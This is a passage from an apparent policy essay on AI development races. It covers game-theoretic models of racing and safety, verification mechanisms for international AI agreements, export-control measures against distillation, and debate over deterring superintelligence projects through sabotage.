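- The team with the highest score, *c − s*, builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and *1 − e* to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

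The letter *e* stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher *µ* means skill matters more relative to cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Suppose there are two teams with an enmity of 1, and both know that the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win by choosing just under 0.3. It would gladly do so, because it would swap a certain loss for a nearly 30% chance of success. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.4. At that point the follower could overtake only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is:

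*s = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1*

Under this equation, if the leader is 0.8 ahead and enmity is 1, the chance of a disaster is 20%. If theft halves the lead and both teams know it, the chance rises to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also compared races in which the teams know different amounts about each other. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (*µ*) | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
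|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell how much cutting corners would help. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, so the worst outcomes come from races in which both teams are weak. If each team also knows its rival's capability, close races are the most dangerous. Close races are more common than races between two weak teams when *µ* is large, so full information is more dangerous than partial information in the first two rows. Full information can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, as in the last row.

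A theft could also bring in a new competitor. Adding a third team to the race in the first row raises the risk under full information from 42% to 53%.

These percentages aren't forecasts. In the model, developers compete for a single prize and decide only once, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can change course after an accident. The model also assumes that safety always slows developers down, although a safer system may be easier to sell. But the conclusion that a smaller lead leaves less room for caution holds regardless of the exact numbers, as long as the leader cares about winning and a follower is willing to take risks to overtake it.

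### When knowing more makes a race safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allow for luck by adding a number, *m*, for how decisive a lead is:

*chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))*

Here *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and the lead is the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning if *m* is 1 and 95% if *m* is 6.

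The journal version of *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu et al., 2024) found that when luck also affects who wins, full information is usually safer than partial information unless a lead is very decisive. In its example, with enmity at 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, partial information becomes safer once the decisiveness of a lead, *m*, reaches about 6. Rivals that know they are close have less reason to cut corners if doing so no longer guarantees victory.

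Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with races from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range missiles by 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. In 1961, the United States had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better observation could have shown the Americans that they were ahead.

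The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik had the opposite effect. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite programme as urgent until Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

These cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it would predict a new race. They do suggest that it is useful to ask whether observation would reveal a large gap or a small one.

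Publishing capabilities would probably reveal a small lead among the leading AI companies. OpenAI's and Anthropic's best public models had similar scores on Anthropic's index in December 2026. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a lead is probably more decisive when competitors are confident about how quickly research will advance, and OpenAI has forecast the pretraining loss at which it expects new capabilities. These are both reasons to think publishing capabilities could make these companies hurry. But followers have repeatedly caught up within months, so a small lead has not been decisive so far.

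Bostrom distinguishes between publishing algorithms and code and publishing what a model can do. Publishing algorithms and code tightens the race directly because it lets rivals catch up. Publishing what a model can do mainly helps other people prepare, for example by showing a government when to intervene. It may still make rivals hurry, but it doesn't give them the means to build the model.

### Could observation calm rivals?

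Governments that can't see what a rival is doing may assume the worst. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how this applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Kreps thinks that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have, and that a faster, more open race might be more stable. Brundage thinks the danger is speed, because it leads companies and states to neglect safety and security.

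Kreps's argument about uncertainty is more convincing than her argument for speed. A state can become more open without going faster, and rapid progress makes its disclosures outdated sooner. Openness helps most when it shows that a developer is holding back. A developer that learns its rival has an excellent model has a reason to hurry. If it could confirm that the rival had stopped training a better one, it could stop too without falling behind.

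### What an agreement would need to reveal

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that developers use to improve their models, whereas OpenAI proposed limiting pretraining loss. In their example, a company normally uses 66% of its computing power to improve its models. Under the agreement, it would use 20% for this work and 51% to serve customers. Because the chips would still earn money, this slowdown would cost less than switching them off.

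Each company would log every job its chips run, including who started it, how long it took and which data it used. The company would then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The public would also see descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities.

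A company could cheat by renting computers that it left out of the logs or by describing capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen think that the basic version could not reliably verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. A thief could also learn a great deal about a developer's methods from the logs, which would record every experiment, so the auditor would have to protect them as carefully as the developer does.

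Agreements between states need stronger checks, because an intelligence service can help a developer cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes several such checks. The table compares what the parties would have to reveal under different agreements.

| What the agreement limits | What inspectors need to see | What can stay secret |
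|---|---|---|
| Where AI chips are | The number of chips and their locations | What the chips are doing |
| The size of training runs | How long chips spend on each job, with checks on a sample | Code and data, if both sides trust the facility that re-runs the sample |
| The share of computing used to improve AI | A log of every job | Most details of individual projects, from everyone except the auditor |
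| What a model can do | Test results from the genuine model | The weights and the test questions, if sealed hardware runs the test |

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately, but most of the other methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote. One of the simplest would limit the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The group could still answer customers' questions, which takes little data from outside the group, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code.

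More physical access can often make up for missing verification technology. If two states don't trust a chip to report what it is doing, they can let inspectors into the building. This makes an early agreement possible, but it also gives inspectors more chances to see things they shouldn't.

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could still perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as training requires fewer chips, the search for hidden sites will fail before other parts of an agreement do.

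Tracking new chips is easier because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. An agreement that started with a good count of existing chips could then rely mostly on tracking new ones.

Keeping model weights secure would help an international agreement on AI work. If a developer's model can run only in monitored data centres, inspectors know where to look. Once someone steals the weights, copies can run anywhere with enough chips, including in countries that never signed the agreement.

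Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that conventional arms control can work for AI. Civilian and military systems use much the same chips and software, so inspectors would have to look deep into both a country's economy and its armed forces. They propose instead that leading states and companies agree on ways to make military AI recognisable, such as separate hardware. Inspections could then be less intrusive, but the agreement wouldn't slow a civilian company building a dangerous model.

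### Government action against distillation

American controls on chip exports are meant to limit Chinese developers' computing power. Distillation weakens these controls, because a developer can acquire some of an American model's skills without the chips used to train it. The controls still limit what the developer can do next. In the earlier example, the follower fell behind again after the theft only because it had fewer chips.

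American policy has not always supported that advantage. In January 2026, the Trump administration eased its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to Chinese companies. It now reviews each sale individually instead of presuming it will refuse. A month later, a senior official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Just Security.

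The White House memo in April and the joint advisory in September were mainly warnings. Just Security argues for penalties that increase in three steps:

1. The government puts DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before selling them American technology, and normally refuses the licences.
2. It bans American cloud companies from providing them with computing power for training, and sanctions the people who ran the distillation campaigns.
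3. It freezes the companies' American assets and penalises foreign businesses that help them.

The companies could avoid or reverse each step by verifiably ending their campaigns. This gives them a reason to change their behaviour, which they would not have if they could neither avoid nor reverse the punishment.

It is less clear that the first step would achieve much. The government put Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but the NSA, CISA and FBI still named it as a distiller in September 2026. The listing wasn't aimed at distillation, but it shows that a company can keep developing AI after losing easy access to American exports. Listed Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the rules.

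Cutting off rented computing power would probably hurt Chinese developers more, because they use data centres abroad to get chips they can't buy at home. It would also be more likely to provoke retaliation. China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics need and that the United States has little capacity to refine.

Sanctions could also make the race more hostile. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity always raises the danger. Governments that are punishing each other's companies may find it harder to agree on inspections. Just Security recommends an exception for discussions of AI safety, which would allow some contact to continue.

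Companies can warn one another about distillation without causing any of these diplomatic problems. OpenAI wants the government to help by sharing intelligence and developing common defences. Just Security objects that warnings make distillation harder but don't punish anyone for trying. Warnings may still be useful against other kinds of attack. A warning about stolen credentials can help a competitor protect itself without revealing what the thief took or how far ahead the victim was, so it needn't make anyone race faster.

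### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state would spy on a rival's project to build superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly everything) and, if it felt threatened enough, sabotage the project. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the attacks could range from hacking to missile strikes on data centres or their power supplies.

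The argument has three steps. A state with superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, so its rivals could not trust its promises to use the technology peacefully. AI projects are easy to attack because they depend on huge buildings and fragile supply chains. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from rushing to build superintelligence, since the others would stop it.

States may not agree that so much is at stake. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even a very advanced AI probably couldn't destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or block every missile. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still lead them to attack.

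AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that states can't observe each other's AI development well enough for deterrence to work. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years. A government might also mistake an ordinary cloud data centre for a secret AI project and attack it.

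Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is about to build superintelligence. If spies would notice 90% of real attempts and raise a false alarm in 10% of other years, about two-thirds of their alarms would be false. If inspections cut that 10% to 1%, only about one in six alarms would be false. The figures are illustrative, but they show why agreed inspections would make this kind of deterrence much less dangerous than it would be with spying alone.

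Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopted their strategy. They want states to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, to begin with mild sabotage, and to develop ways to verify each other's activities. As a more specific warning sign than a large data centre, they propose a project in which AI systems do all the research for the next generation of AI.

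The reply shows that the strategy didn't create the problem, but not that states could recognise this warning sign in time. Outsiders learned of Anthropic's recent internal models only because the company disclosed them. To find out how much of its research was done by AI, a state would need spies inside the company or the company's cooperation.

Someone who can see how a project's AI does research can often copy its methods. AI Frontiers points out that little separates watching a rival from stealing its secrets to get ahead. The victim can't easily tell which the spy intended, so spying meant to prevent a dangerous race could speed one up.

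Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to remain visible and vulnerable to each other, and warn that a state could see heavy protection against sabotage as a serious escalation. This conflicts with the case for SL5. An isolated site with armed guards and vetted staff would be much harder to steal from, but also much harder to watch, and a rival might infer from the security that something important was happening inside.

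The conflict is only partial, because a developer could make theft very difficult and still leave its project open to attack. Limits on outgoing data stop a thief from copying the weights, but they don't protect a data centre from a missile or a power cut. Isolation from the internet is harder to reconcile with the strategy, because it keeps out hackers whether they want to copy a model or disrupt its training. If states could no longer hack a project, they might have to choose between doing nothing and attacking it much more violently.

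Some critics would rather reduce the reasons for an attack than rely on the threat of one. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, so that the United States could be safe without winning the race outright or slowing its own progress. A rival has less reason to sabotage a project that could recover within days. But recovering quickly requires spare sites and backup copies of the weights, and each copy must also be protected from theft.
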